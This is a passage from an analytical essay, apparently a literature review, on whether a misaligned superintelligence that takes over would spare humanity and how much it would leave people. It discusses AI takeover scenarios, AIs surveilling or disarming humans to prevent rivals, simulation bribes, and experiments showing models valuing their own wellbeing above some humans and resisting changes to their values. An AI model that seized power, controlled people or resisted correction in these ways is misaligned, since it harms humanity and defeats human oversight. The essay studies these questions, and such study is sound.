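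Christiano estimated that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on respecting the preferences of any weak beings it met. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He was surprised that they were so sure AI would be a million times less kind, since humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed.

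He also thinks that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that some of them are kind. Suppose an AI has a thousand minor motives, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is then about 63 per cent. If each motive's chance is only one in a million, the chance of at least one falls to about 0.1 per cent. Messiness therefore helps only if kind motives aren't extremely rare, and Yudkowsky thinks they are extremely rare.

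On Christiano's summary of Yudkowsky's view, human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track every debt and family tie, and understood other people through empathy. On this view, perhaps 5 per cent of other evolved species might have become kind, and almost no AI systems built by machine learning would. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes humans less likely to be an extreme case, which they could easily be if their kindness had a single freakish cause. If ten separate causes each added a little, other minds would probably have some causes of their own, and total kindness would tend to be closer together across minds.

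AI systems have some concern for humans. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for doing things that people like. Christiano thinks these pressures are at least as likely to produce kindness as the ones that acted on early humans. Developers can't reliably give AI the values they intend, but he doesn't think this undermines his argument, because humans evolved to be kind without anyone deliberately making them so.

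Christiano also considers whether humans are a biased example, chosen because they happen to have the trait in question. Expecting AI to like art because humans do would be a mistake, since humans ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, even if the species itself was not. He therefore treats humans as a fair example, though they are only one example.

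The objection Christiano found most persuasive is that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes more capable. A clever system has more opportunity to notice when kindness loses it reward. He accepted that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. But he doubted that ordinary training is like this, and much of it may not bear on kindness. A reward for correct computer code, for example, neither favours nor penalises concern for people's wishes. He thought such considerations could bring the probability of an AI being slightly kind down to 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero.

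Other participants thought Christiano had too high an opinion of humans. One pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a slight concern for cows does little for a cow when someone has a stronger motive to eat it. Another noted that many people have felt no kindness towards outsiders, and that a system trained to imitate people could imitate them. Christiano had already set aside AI systems with strong preferences that conflict with human survival. He was answering only the claim that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms. The comparison with farming is also weaker for a superintelligence, which would not need anything humans produce. But humans are evidence that the same species can care about weaker beings and mistreat them on an enormous scale.

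### What would an AI do to people it wanted to help?

Soares accepted that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find that way. An AI might simply grant wishes, for instance, and all but the most careful people would ruin themselves with theirs. He also asked what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether the baby would get to grow up. Soares would want an AI to act on what people would choose if they were wiser and better informed, which Yudkowsky calls their extrapolated volition. Soares thinks this is a small part of what "satisfying preferences" could mean.

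He also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its desires. If he is right, there is no example of the motive that Christiano hopes AI will have. The fish example also shows why an AI that was willing to use a trillionth of its resources on people as they are might still not do so, because it could use those resources on a version of people that it liked better.

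Christiano answered that ordinary people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated it. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that the humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live, and will transform it in a way that it would find about as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second prediction gave a misleading account of how values work. He argued that trying to respect someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence, and that an AI wouldn't need a theory of extrapolated volition to work out that people don't want to die. He made an exception for some utilitarians, who might impose help that people found as bad as murder.

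Soares said he was less worried about help that people plainly hated than about help given to creatures with inconsistent preferences, who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He noted that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and that some would commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power.

This is a serious worry about the quality of the future but a weak reason to expect extinction, because people have to be alive to make a series of bad choices. Soares partly conceded this, saying the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred. He put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 or more. He had said earlier that most forms of caring would probably leave people dead, though he wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90 per cent.

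In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive careful thought. He expected the concept to stop making sense to an AI as it became more intelligent, just as personal identity might stop making sense to people who could copy themselves and edit their memories. He thought he might himself conclude that beings who happened to be alive in 2022 deserved no more consideration than others who could exist instead. In his analogy, someone from an ancient society is shocked to learn that people in the future will do nothing for the gods in the sky. The people in the future do nothing because they no longer believe the gods exist, not because they have become callous.

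Christiano pointed out that this was a prediction that humans would lose nearly all their kindness to existing beings if they thought for long enough. Greenblatt said this implied that humanity, on reflection, would choose to end human life and use the resources for something else, even if some people wanted to go on living. He found that implausible. The analogy with gods is also weak in one respect, because people lost interest in gods when they stopped believing in them, and an AI would have no reason to stop believing humans exist. It might still decide that "what humans want" is too vague an idea to act on.

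Nesov suggested a form of kindness that avoids most of these problems. An AI could set aside some computing power for people and their surroundings, and leave them alone. It wouldn't need to know what people want, or which of their wishes they would endorse on reflection. But people left entirely alone could destroy themselves, so an AI that wanted them to last would have to decide when to interfere.

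### The narrow target

Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made Soares's side of the debate part of their public case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI must care about people "in precisely the right way" to give them anything worth having. They object to the idea that alignment is a single scale, on which an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent good. An AI with most human values might still lack an essential one. If it lacked only a taste for novelty, it might make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever.

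They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI does acquire a preference for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They expect its other preferences to distort this one. Even people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. The preference could also mean many different things. Their examples include an AI that:

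- grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction;
- governs people forever by the values of the 2020s, however much wiser they become;
- counts nearly all life forms equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animal.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are illustrations, not predictions. Christiano's reply about consulting the people concerned works well against the AI that grants wishes, because nearly everyone would object to a wish for humanity's destruction. An AI that listened to objections would also struggle to enforce the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. The reply doesn't work against the AI with the nematodes, because that AI is mistaken about whom to help. An AI trained on human writing would know that "people" doesn't normally include worms, but it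 could know what the word means without caring about the things it refers to.

A long list of bad interpretations also doesn't show that a good one is unlikely. People could misunderstand a request for a cup of tea in countless ways, but most still bring tea. The list would be more worrying if training did nothing to favour the ordinary interpretation. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only guesses about whether it does. They suspect that people pick up values from their surroundings because of peer pressure and a tribal past, which AI systems don't share. They also mostly expect any preference for the ordinary interpretation to disappear once an AI starts to reflect on its goals and modify itself. They accept that engineers could one day build an AI that wants to do what people mean, but not with current methods, which grow AI systems that nobody understands in detail.

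More kinds of concern would also keep humanity alive than would give it a good future. The supplement describes seven ways for an AI to care about humanity badly, and humanity clearly dies out in only one of them. In most of the others people live on, though some ruin their own minds, some suffer in a world where cruelty is indulged as readily as love, and some exist only as software under a permanent dictator. These outcomes would be terrible, but most involve disempowerment rather than extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even a small enclosure of happy humans unlikely, because they expect AI to be much stranger than any of their examples.

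In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes wanting matter arranged in a certain way from being nice to others whose values differ, a distinction that helps explain why the size of the target is so hard to judge. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with happiness would have the same reason to kill everyone as one that wanted paperclips, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce either. Niceness might protect people where good values of this kind would not, even in an AI with very odd goals, because it involves treating people's wish to live as a reason not to kill them.

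Carlsmith connects niceness with the liberal idea that people have a sphere of their own, in which others shouldn't interfere. He gives the example of law-abiding citizens who mainly want to spend their own money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. A tolerant neighbour may think this a waste but doesn't seize their gardens. An AI with a similar respect for boundaries would need to know much less about human welfare than one trying to make people flourish. But the boundaries are hard to draw, and philosophers still disagree about when something becomes someone's property and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of agents would arrive at this ethic, and he quotes Yudkowsky, who considers niceness "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures".

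Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how an AI's training would go wrong. If a misaligned AI ends up with a distorted version of what its developers wanted, it could easily still care somewhat about people. If it ends up with unrelated goals and only pretends to share the intended ones, it has no particular reason to care about anyone. Several commenters thought that Christiano expects the first outcome and that Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second.

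### Evidence from present AI systems

Researchers can at least test whether today's AI systems have consistent preferences about people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model might favour whichever option comes first.

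They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that an AI prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the AI should choose each of them half the time. If the gap between the averages equals the square root in the formula, it should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time. If an AI answered at random, or went round in circles, no set of utilities would predict its choices well.

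Larger models had more consistent preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, meaning that a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When asked open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but the fitted utilities still often failed to predict the models' answers.

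To find out how models trade off lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants for the group. By comparing two curves, Mazeika and colleagues could work out how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly.

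These results are disturbing for anyone who wants AI to treat people equally, but less discouraging about whether people would survive. A tenfold difference between nationalities is tiny compared with the factor of a billion or more between full and minimal concern. An AI that gave Americans a tenth of the weight it gave Japanese people could still give Americans far more weight than their survival required. The value GPT-4o placed on itself is more worrying, because a takeover might force an AI to choose between its own interests and people's lives.

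The shape of the curve also matters. On a logarithmic scale, going from ten lives to a hundred adds as much as going from a million to ten million. An AI that valued galaxies this way would lose about *a* × *c* in utility by giving up a fraction *c* of them, however many it had. It would sacrifice a fixed fraction of its resources for people, which is the kind of concern that the argument for disempowerment depends on. But the researchers fitted these curves to lives and wellbeing. A model could value lives on a logarithmic scale and still value each additional galaxy as much as the last.

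Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Larger models tended to disfavour outcomes in which AI gained power by force, although some capable models did not. Most models moderately favoured AI gaining power without force. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which would help preserve concern for people in an AI that already had it but make an AI without it harder to correct.

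The researchers also offered models $1,000 immediately or a different amount after a delay of between one month and five years. GPT-4o discounted later money hyperbolically, as people tend to, meaning that its discount rate was high for short delays and lower for longer ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models place considerable weight on the future. But an AI with minimal concern for humans would not accept a month's delay for their sake even if its discount rate were only two millionths of one per cent a year, and any discounting detectable in choices between sums of money is far higher than that. However, people have ordinary reasons to prefer money sooner, and a model may have learned to answer as they do.

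Newer models show the same consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes to do with religion, animals, countries and policy. The researchers fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. Across all 28 combinations of model and subject, the predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent. The researchers fitted these rankings to prepare for experiments on behaviour, which showed that a model can rank outcomes very consistently without the ranking giving it much incentive to act. The paper's subtitle calls this a "utility-behavior gap".

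That gap makes it hard to learn about superintelligence from questionnaires. A model that answers "A" gives up nothing, but the argument for survival depends on an AI being willing to give up billions of stars. The questions about lives mostly compare people with other people, whereas a superintelligence would weigh people against every other use of its resources. No test of this kind could distinguish an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on humanity from one that would spend nothing.

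Training also makes kind answers hard to interpret. Christiano sees the rewards AI systems get for pleasing people as a reason to expect real kindness, but an AI that cared nothing for people would give the same answers if it had learned what its developers reward. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good behaviour now is fairly weak evidence of what an AI will do when it has far more options and can reshape the world. Developers can change the answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They didn't test whether preferences instilled by training would survive in a much more capable system that could rewrite itself or design its successor.

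The experiments count against the assumption that an AI's preferences will have nothing to do with people. Models trained on human writing have detailed and fairly stable preferences about human lives, and larger models tend to have more similar preferences. It is less clear whether people would be safe with an AI that acted on such preferences, since GPT-4o values itself above many people.

### Reasons to spare humans without caring about them

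An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if it expected something in return. Humans could offer little themselves, but a more powerful civilisation elsewhere might reward the AI for sparing them. Christiano thinks such reasons matter more than kindness, though he finds the two hard to separate. For example, people who spare someone weaker may be thinking that they could have been the weaker one.

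Before his debate with Christiano, Soares had argued against people who thought that very rational agents would be generous to one another. In his view, an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only when cooperation gets it more paperclips. If humans release such an AI in the hope that it will later share the universe, it gains nothing by sharing, because it is already free. For its promise to matter, humans would have to read its mind well enough to release it if and only if it was going to keep its word. Soares thinks that anyone who understood AI that well could probably build one with good values instead, and would have no need to bargain.

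*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a trade that doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the AI is thinking. Suppose humanity, or a similar species, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and then spreads across the universe. That civilization could run many simulations of societies about to build AGI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If an AI takes over in a simulation and leaves the people unharmed, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a server to run on.

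An AI that takes over in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is, and suppose that sparing humans means giving up one planet. Sparing them gains the AI ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one planet with probability 1 − *p*, so it should spare them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

or whenever *p* is greater than 1/11, about 9 per cent. Matolcsi thinks that *p* could be much higher, because there would be more simulated societies on the verge of AGI than real ones.

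Ten planets would probably be too small a reward. If keeping the Earth livable delayed an AI's expansion by a month, the AI would lose between a few billion and a few hundred billion stars, depending on how many are within reach. At even odds, the simulators would have to offer each AI at least as many stars as it stood to lose. That is only about 7 parts in a trillion of everything they could reach, so a successful civilisation might be able to give that much. But it would have to reward every simulated AI that behaved well, and making *p* large would take many simulations.

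Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to commit itself before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, by rewriting its own code so that it will never harm the humans on Earth. It would then be unable to change its mind if it later discovered it was in the real world. An AI that starts testing its surroundings before making this commitment loses the reward.

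The proposal doesn't depend on an unusual theory of rational choice. Writers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade, because the two parties never meet and can influence each other only through predictions of each other's behaviour. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argued that trade through simulations can work even on theories of rational choice that count only the effects an action causes. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation can treat the planets as an ordinary reward for good behaviour.

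Soares has raised three objections to trades of this kind, which Matolcsi quotes and answers. One is that there may be hardly any successful civilisations to offer such trades. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a random event happens in some branch of reality, so humanity might succeed in some branches and fail in others. But if success from here would take 75 coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads, humanity would succeed in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². That is roughly the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could offer barely one star for each failed branch even if they gave up everything they had. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad. He also sees no reason to count only the branches that split off from now on, since versions of humanity whose histories diverged from ours over the past 200 years might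 have handled AI much better.

Soares also doubts that the survivors would know what to offer, since different AI systems would want different things. This makes bargaining hard for parties who must guess each other's goals, but it is less of a problem for simulators, who could watch what an AI did and would be offering planets, which almost any AI could use. Soares also expects the survivors to have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi replies that a small minority could provide the resources for the whole scheme, and says that he would contribute.

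Aliens might also pay for humans in this universe. Soares grants that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met a civilisation willing to buy the scans and give the people somewhere to live. He doesn't count this as humans making a bargain, because the outcome would depend on the aliens' compassion. It would also be a strange kind of survival, since everyone would die without agreeing to it and might wait billions of years for a buyer.

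Greenblatt thinks Soares is right that decision theory won't get humans half the universe, but wrong to extend that conclusion to a tiny fraction of it. Soares has allowed that survivors in other branches might make a trade that lets humans keep an asteroid, though he thought it "pretty dicey". Matolcsi is more hopeful, but he also asks for very little. Under his proposed trade, people would keep the Earth and the AI would take the rest, and he has some sympathy with the view that this would still be a huge tragedy.

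## Why would AI systems that spare humans keep nearly all the power?

An AI might spare people out of kindness, out of respect for their wish to live, or in the hope that some distant civilisation would reward it. None of these motives requires it to give people much. To keep everyone alive, it would probably have to give up a few trillionths of the resources within its reach, and it could keep the rest without acting against its concern for humans.

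*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* turns this observation into an argument. Put in order, Nesov's premises are:

1. AI systems gain an overwhelming advantage over humanity.
2. They endorse human welfare slightly, about as much as people would endorse the welfare of a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.
3. Once they have set aside some matter for humans, making life there good takes little more.
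4. They have no use for humans, and so no reason to exploit them.
5. Matter is finite, and the AI systems put their own aims ahead of humanity's.

If all five hold, humanity survives and lives comfortably on a tiny share of the cosmic endowment, and it can never enlarge that share.

### How the premises fit together

Nesov attributes the AI systems' advantage mainly to abilities other than superior intelligence. AI systems can think faster than brains, learn many things at once and merge the results into a single mind, and copy a mind with almost no effort. The first AGIs could therefore transform the world even if they were no smarter than the smartest people.

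How quickly this advantage would become overwhelming is less clear. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expected superintelligence less than six months after AGI. Another thought the transition would be much slower because of limits on energy, capital and materials, regulation, and the difficulty an AI would have building successors it could trust. Nesov's argument is compatible with either view because it only requires the advantage to arrive eventually. It also doesn't depend on a single AI becoming dominant. The commenter who expected a fast transition pointed out that colonial powers fought one another constantly while taking over other people's countries.

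In Nesov's comparison, people would save octopuses if doing so took very few resources and was completely safe. Someone could sincerely hold that attitude and still refuse to give the octopuses half the ocean or let them build submarines. An AI with the same attitude would keep humans alive but limit both what they received and what they could do.

Nesov also thinks disempowerment is the only hardship such an AI would have a reason to impose. A superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty with technology it already had, but to make people powerful it would have to give them matter, which it cannot produce more of. An AI with no use for people would have no motive to exploit them, but they would also have no bargaining power. Humans living on an allotment from AI systems would have nothing to withhold, unlike workers, who can strike because someone needs their work.

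Nesov compares AI with alien civilisations, another possible rival for the endowment. Aliens may claim part of the reachable universe, but they would start from very far away. Both sides would probably reach the limits of technology long before they met, so neither would have a technical advantage at the border. AGI would be a rival species starting from the same planet, so whatever it took would come out of humanity's part. It wouldn't help humanity against the aliens either, since a mature civilisation from Earth would spread with the same capabilities whoever controlled it.

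Nesov therefore thinks that most debates about how fast to build AGI use the wrong timescale. If humanity waited 1,000 years before creating superintelligence, it would lose about a five-millionth of the endowment, at Ord's rate of about one part in five billion a year. If it then kept the rest, it would have about a billion times as much as if it were left with a billionth. Some other disaster might strike during those 1,000 years, but Nesov replies that almost all the existential risks on that timescale are of humanity's own making, and that a species able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control the others too. Enforcing such a pause would be some evidence of that, although engineered diseases might be harder to police than large data centres.

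### Early AGIs might delay superintelligence themselves

The argument works only if the superintelligences that eventually take charge inherit the first AGIs' slight concern for humans. Nesov thinks a pause led by the AGIs could make this more likely.

The first AGIs would face a version of the problem that humans face now, because a superintelligence might not share their goals, whether they or a company built it. Nesov uses "superalignment" to mean aligning a superintelligence with the interests of weaker beings that already exist, whether humans or the first AGIs. He suggests that as AGIs became smarter and saner than people, they might take the danger more seriously and oppose building superintelligence until someone knew how to do it safely. Meanwhile, companies would keep building more capable systems, and society would keep handing over control. Eventually, factions of AGIs might have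 enough influence to enforce a lasting pause. Superintelligence might then arrive decades after it first became technically possible, and it would be aligned with the AGIs that had waited for it.

Nesov also describes two ways this might not happen. Superalignment could turn out to be easy, in which case the first AGIs might soon build a superintelligence aligned with humanity's interests or with their own. Or a reckless company might build a superintelligence before anyone coordinated a pause.

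The pause would matter to humans because the first AGIs could pass on values they learned from people. Nesov thinks developers may be able to build AGI with fundamentally the same methods as today's chatbots, which learn from human writing and then from people's preferences between answers. If AGIs came to care slightly about humanity in this way, and were then very careful to align superintelligence with themselves, the superintelligence would also care slightly about humanity.

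A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* had made a similar argument two years earlier, also using octopuses. The commenter expected AI systems with messy values, loosely inspired by human culture, to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, whether humans or octopus people. Such systems would not want to create humans if there were none. When designing a superintelligence, they would not give it goals that violated their principles, even if respecting those principles seemed to waste resources. The orthogonality thesis doesn't count against this, because it is about which goals are possible, and the commenter was predicting which goals these designers would choose.

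One reader of Nesov's essay thought the pause unlikely and expected any real AGI to favour faster progress. AGIs would pause only if they preferred their present values to the possibly better values of smarter successors. Many humans have that preference, but the reader saw no reason to expect it in AI. Bostrom gave one reason when he argued that agents with almost any goal will want to keep it, since they are less likely to achieve a goal they no longer have. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger language models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, although answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what an AGI would do. Even AGIs that wanted a pause would find it harder to enforce one, because they would have to restrain companies and governments that were racing one another, some of which would have obedient AGIs of their own.

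A long pause before superintelligence would also weaken Nesov's argument in one respect. Until superintelligence arrived, the AGIs would not have an overwhelming advantage over humans who were using AGIs too, though Nesov thinks the AGIs would be favoured in a conflict and that people would be giving up control voluntarily anyway. He believes this period would decide whether many people died and whether humanity got more than a sliver of the endowment. If it lasted for decades, people would have time to bargain for a larger share while they still had leverage.

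### Sparing people safely means controlling them

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing those people would be easier than watching them. An AI that cared only slightly about humans would have to deal with the same threat before it could spare them.

An AI that cared less about humans would have to control them more tightly if it kept them alive. Suppose an AI would give up at most a billionth of its resources for humans, and a rival built by humans would take everything it had. The AI should then tolerate at most a one-in-a-billion chance that humans ever build such a rival. Spread evenly over a billion years, that is a chance of about 10⁻¹⁸ a year. It is hard to see how people could remain free to do AI research, or even to own powerful computers, with the risk that low. An AI that cared a million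 times more would accept a risk of one in a thousand and could leave people much freer.

The main reply to Soares is that controlling humans would take few resources. One commenter on his post argued that guarding humans would only require more copies of machines that an AI society would already use everywhere else. In a related discussion, a participant pictured small superintelligent drones that watched every person and could stop any physical action, with controls built into every computer and robot. People could otherwise live in great wealth. If an AI spent a kilowatt on guarding each person, ten times what a human body uses, it would need 8 terawatts for everyone alive. That is about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the sun's output, so even an AI with only one star and minimal concern for humans would readily spend it.

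Another participant doubted that the guards could succeed forever, because life might last 10³⁶ years, long enough for a genius like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to work out in his head how to program an AGI and find somewhere to run it unobserved. The participant added that the AI should compare the threat with what it would lose by killing everyone, which might be far less than the threat. An indifferent AI would decide on that comparison alone, but an AI with minimal concern for people would also value their lives, so it would kill them only if the threat exceeded what it was willing to lose to spare them.

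A commenter on Soares's post proposed a cruder method: the AI could destroy all human technology and leave the people, since eight billion people living as their ancestors did 200,000 years ago would be unlikely to build a rival soon. The commenter acknowledged that most people might die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains.

Someone else doubted that humans would be much of a threat, because a superintelligence could build better successors than people could and so had more reason to worry that its own successors would have different goals. Another commenter replied that it could face both problems. How serious the human threat is probably depends on when the AI takes power. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt points out that an AI without total dominance might significantly improve its odds of keeping power by exterminating most people. Once AI systems had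 spread across many galaxies with mature technology, a rival built by humans could do only local damage. The AI systems could then safely relax their control, but by then they would already have claimed nearly everything that people might have used their freedom to reach.

The reply about guards therefore answers Soares's argument for extinction by describing a form of disempowerment. Nesov accepts this and expects a superintelligence to make humanity "harmless", perhaps by giving people no direct access to the physical world. They might live as software on computers that the AI systems run. He says this would not require altering people's minds so that they could never think of resisting.

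In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that people in this position could still make their own decisions. The laws of physics carry out everything a person does, and nobody concludes that physics made the person's choices. He thinks a superintelligence could carry out people's decisions in the same way. But experience shapes people, so a superintelligence could steer someone by choosing what happened to them. Nesov proposes considering all the lives a person might have led and excluding those in which something rewrote the person's brain or manipulated them. The choices the person makes across the remaining lives count as their own. The superintelligence could not make these choices for them, because the choices would then no longer be theirs.

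One reader objected that people surrounded by superintelligence would defer to it and never develop skills such as resisting short-term urges. Another weakness of the comparison with physics is that a superintelligence, unlike physics, could decide to stop carrying out people's choices. People might therefore control their own lives only as long as the AI systems allowed it, with no way to enforce the arrangement.

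### How many stars would each person get?

How much each person would have depends heavily on the size of humanity's share. If the four billion galaxies within reach contain 100 billion stars each, there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars in total. The table shows how many stars each person would have if different shares were divided equally among eight billion people.

| Humanity's share of the endowment | Stars for humanity | Stars per person |
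|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 × 10²⁰ | 50 billion |
| A tenth | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion |
| A thousandth | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 50 million |
| A billionth | 400 billion | 50 |
| A trillionth | 400 million | 1/20 |
| The solar system only | 1 | about 1/8,000,000,000 |

In an exchange in early 2026, Nesov proposed a test for whether humans had avoided permanent disempowerment. Individual people would have to end up with "at least stars", or the equivalent computing power, for much longer than trillions of years. The other participant had wanted to know whether AI systems had gained their resources legitimately. Nesov wanted to judge the outcome only by what people had at the end, because he thought a far more capable AI economy could too easily make the process look fair, for example through trade agreements or by getting people to appoint AI successors.

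By this test, humanity would be disempowered with a trillionth of the endowment but not with a billionth, which would give each person 50 stars. The dividing line of one star each is at 20 trillionths, which is inside the range of minimal concern. The result also depends on how many stars the endowment contains. With Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, a trillionth would give each person between an eighth of a star and 12 stars, so even the smallest amount of minimal concern might be enough to pass the test.

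This fits poorly with a definition of disempowerment as having only a tiny share, since a billionth is tiny and AI systems would still hold the rest of the endowment and make nearly all the decisions about it. The stars test instead measures how far an individual could develop. Nesov observes that only so much matter can gather around one star, and that a mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals to cross between them. Someone with a whole star might therefore grow into a mind comparable with an AI that also used one star. But humanity could pass the test and still have almost no say in what happened to the galaxies.

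Dividing the stars among the people alive today is also generous, because it leaves none for their descendants. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year and nobody died, each person's share would fall from 50 stars to one in about 400 years. Humanity would have to stop growing almost immediately to pass the test for trillions of years.

An AI that spared people might give them far less than a billionth of its resources. Its main loss from sparing them would be galaxies that move out of range while it delays its expansion, and neither the AI nor people would get those. If it only wanted people to stay alive, it could leave them just the solar system. Eight billion people would then share one star out of 4 × 10²⁰, which falls far short of Nesov's test. People would receive even a twentieth of a star each only if the AI also wanted them to have resources.

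### Is disempowerment a knife's edge?

Some critics think AI systems would be unlikely to spare people without also sharing with them. One reader of Nesov's essay called the balance fragile, and in early 2026 another critic compared it to a knife's edge. AI systems would have to care enough about humans not to kill them as rivals or as a by-product of industry, but too little to respect their wishes for long lives or a part of the cosmos. The second critic expected the future to end reliably in either extinction or utopia.

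An AI could leave people with anything between the solar system and a tenth of the endowment, which is 40 billion billion times as much. But outcomes in this range could still be unlikely if AI systems tend to care either a great deal about humans or not at all.

The critic thought utopia fairly likely because human welfare would take so little of the available resources. That is a good reason to expect comfortable lives, but an AI that can make everyone happy with a billionth of the resources has no need to give humans a large share. The disagreement is also partly about words, because the critic imagined a middle outcome in which AI systems preserved the human status quo, including short lives, while Nesov's version allows people to live for trillions of years. The critic might regard Nesov's version as close to utopia, since he or she cared more about guarantees for existing people than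 about creating additional happy ones.

Nesov thinks AI systems are on course to become strange artificial humans, somewhat smarter than people and about as well aligned with humanity as people are with one another. He expects there to be a great many of them, and that they will eventually learn to build superintelligence aligned with themselves. He does not think they would give humanity a tenth of the endowment, or even a hundredth, just because humans were there first and would like to have it.

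Respect for boundaries could reasonably explain why AI systems might spare humans but keep nearly all the power. An AI that respects boundaries would leave people what they already have, including the Earth, but that principle would give it no reason to hand over other galaxies. This outcome would not require a fine balance between two extremes, because an AI with moderately more respect for boundaries would do the same.

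In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt also gives a high probability to AI systems caring about humans only slightly. He guesses there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and perhaps a 30 per cent chance that they would have a large one, meaning they would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. If the first figure includes the second, the chance of a small motivation is 55 per cent. Even AI systems with a large motivation might give people very little, because keeping them alive would take only a few trillionths of those resources. These are one person's rough estimates, but they show that someone can expect AI systems to care quite strongly about human survival without expecting them to share power.

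A better objection starts from Nesov's own prediction that there will be many AI systems. If they divided the endowment among themselves, humanity's share would depend on their average generosity, and a few unusually generous systems could raise that average enormously. Suppose that systems holding a combined thousandth of all resources gave half of their holdings to humans, and the rest gave nothing. Humanity would get one part in 2,000, which is 500,000 times as much as a billionth and comes to 25 million stars per person. People would pass Nesov's test easily. They would still hold only a twentieth of 1 per cent of the endowment, so the objection doesn't support the critic's prediction of utopia or extinction, but it makes the smallest shares look less likely than they would if we considered only a typical AI's attitude. It also assumes that the generous systems would keep their resources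 long enough to give them away.

### Would AI systems want so much?

Nesov's conclusion also depends on AI systems wanting most of the matter they can reach. One reader of his essay asked why intelligence should be greedy, noting that many human philosophies and religions praise balance and detachment. The reader wondered whether the urge to grow and reproduce comes from being made of living cells, in which case an intelligence without cells might not have it. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence might have little interest in autonomy and might prefer to see what humans and AI could achieve together.

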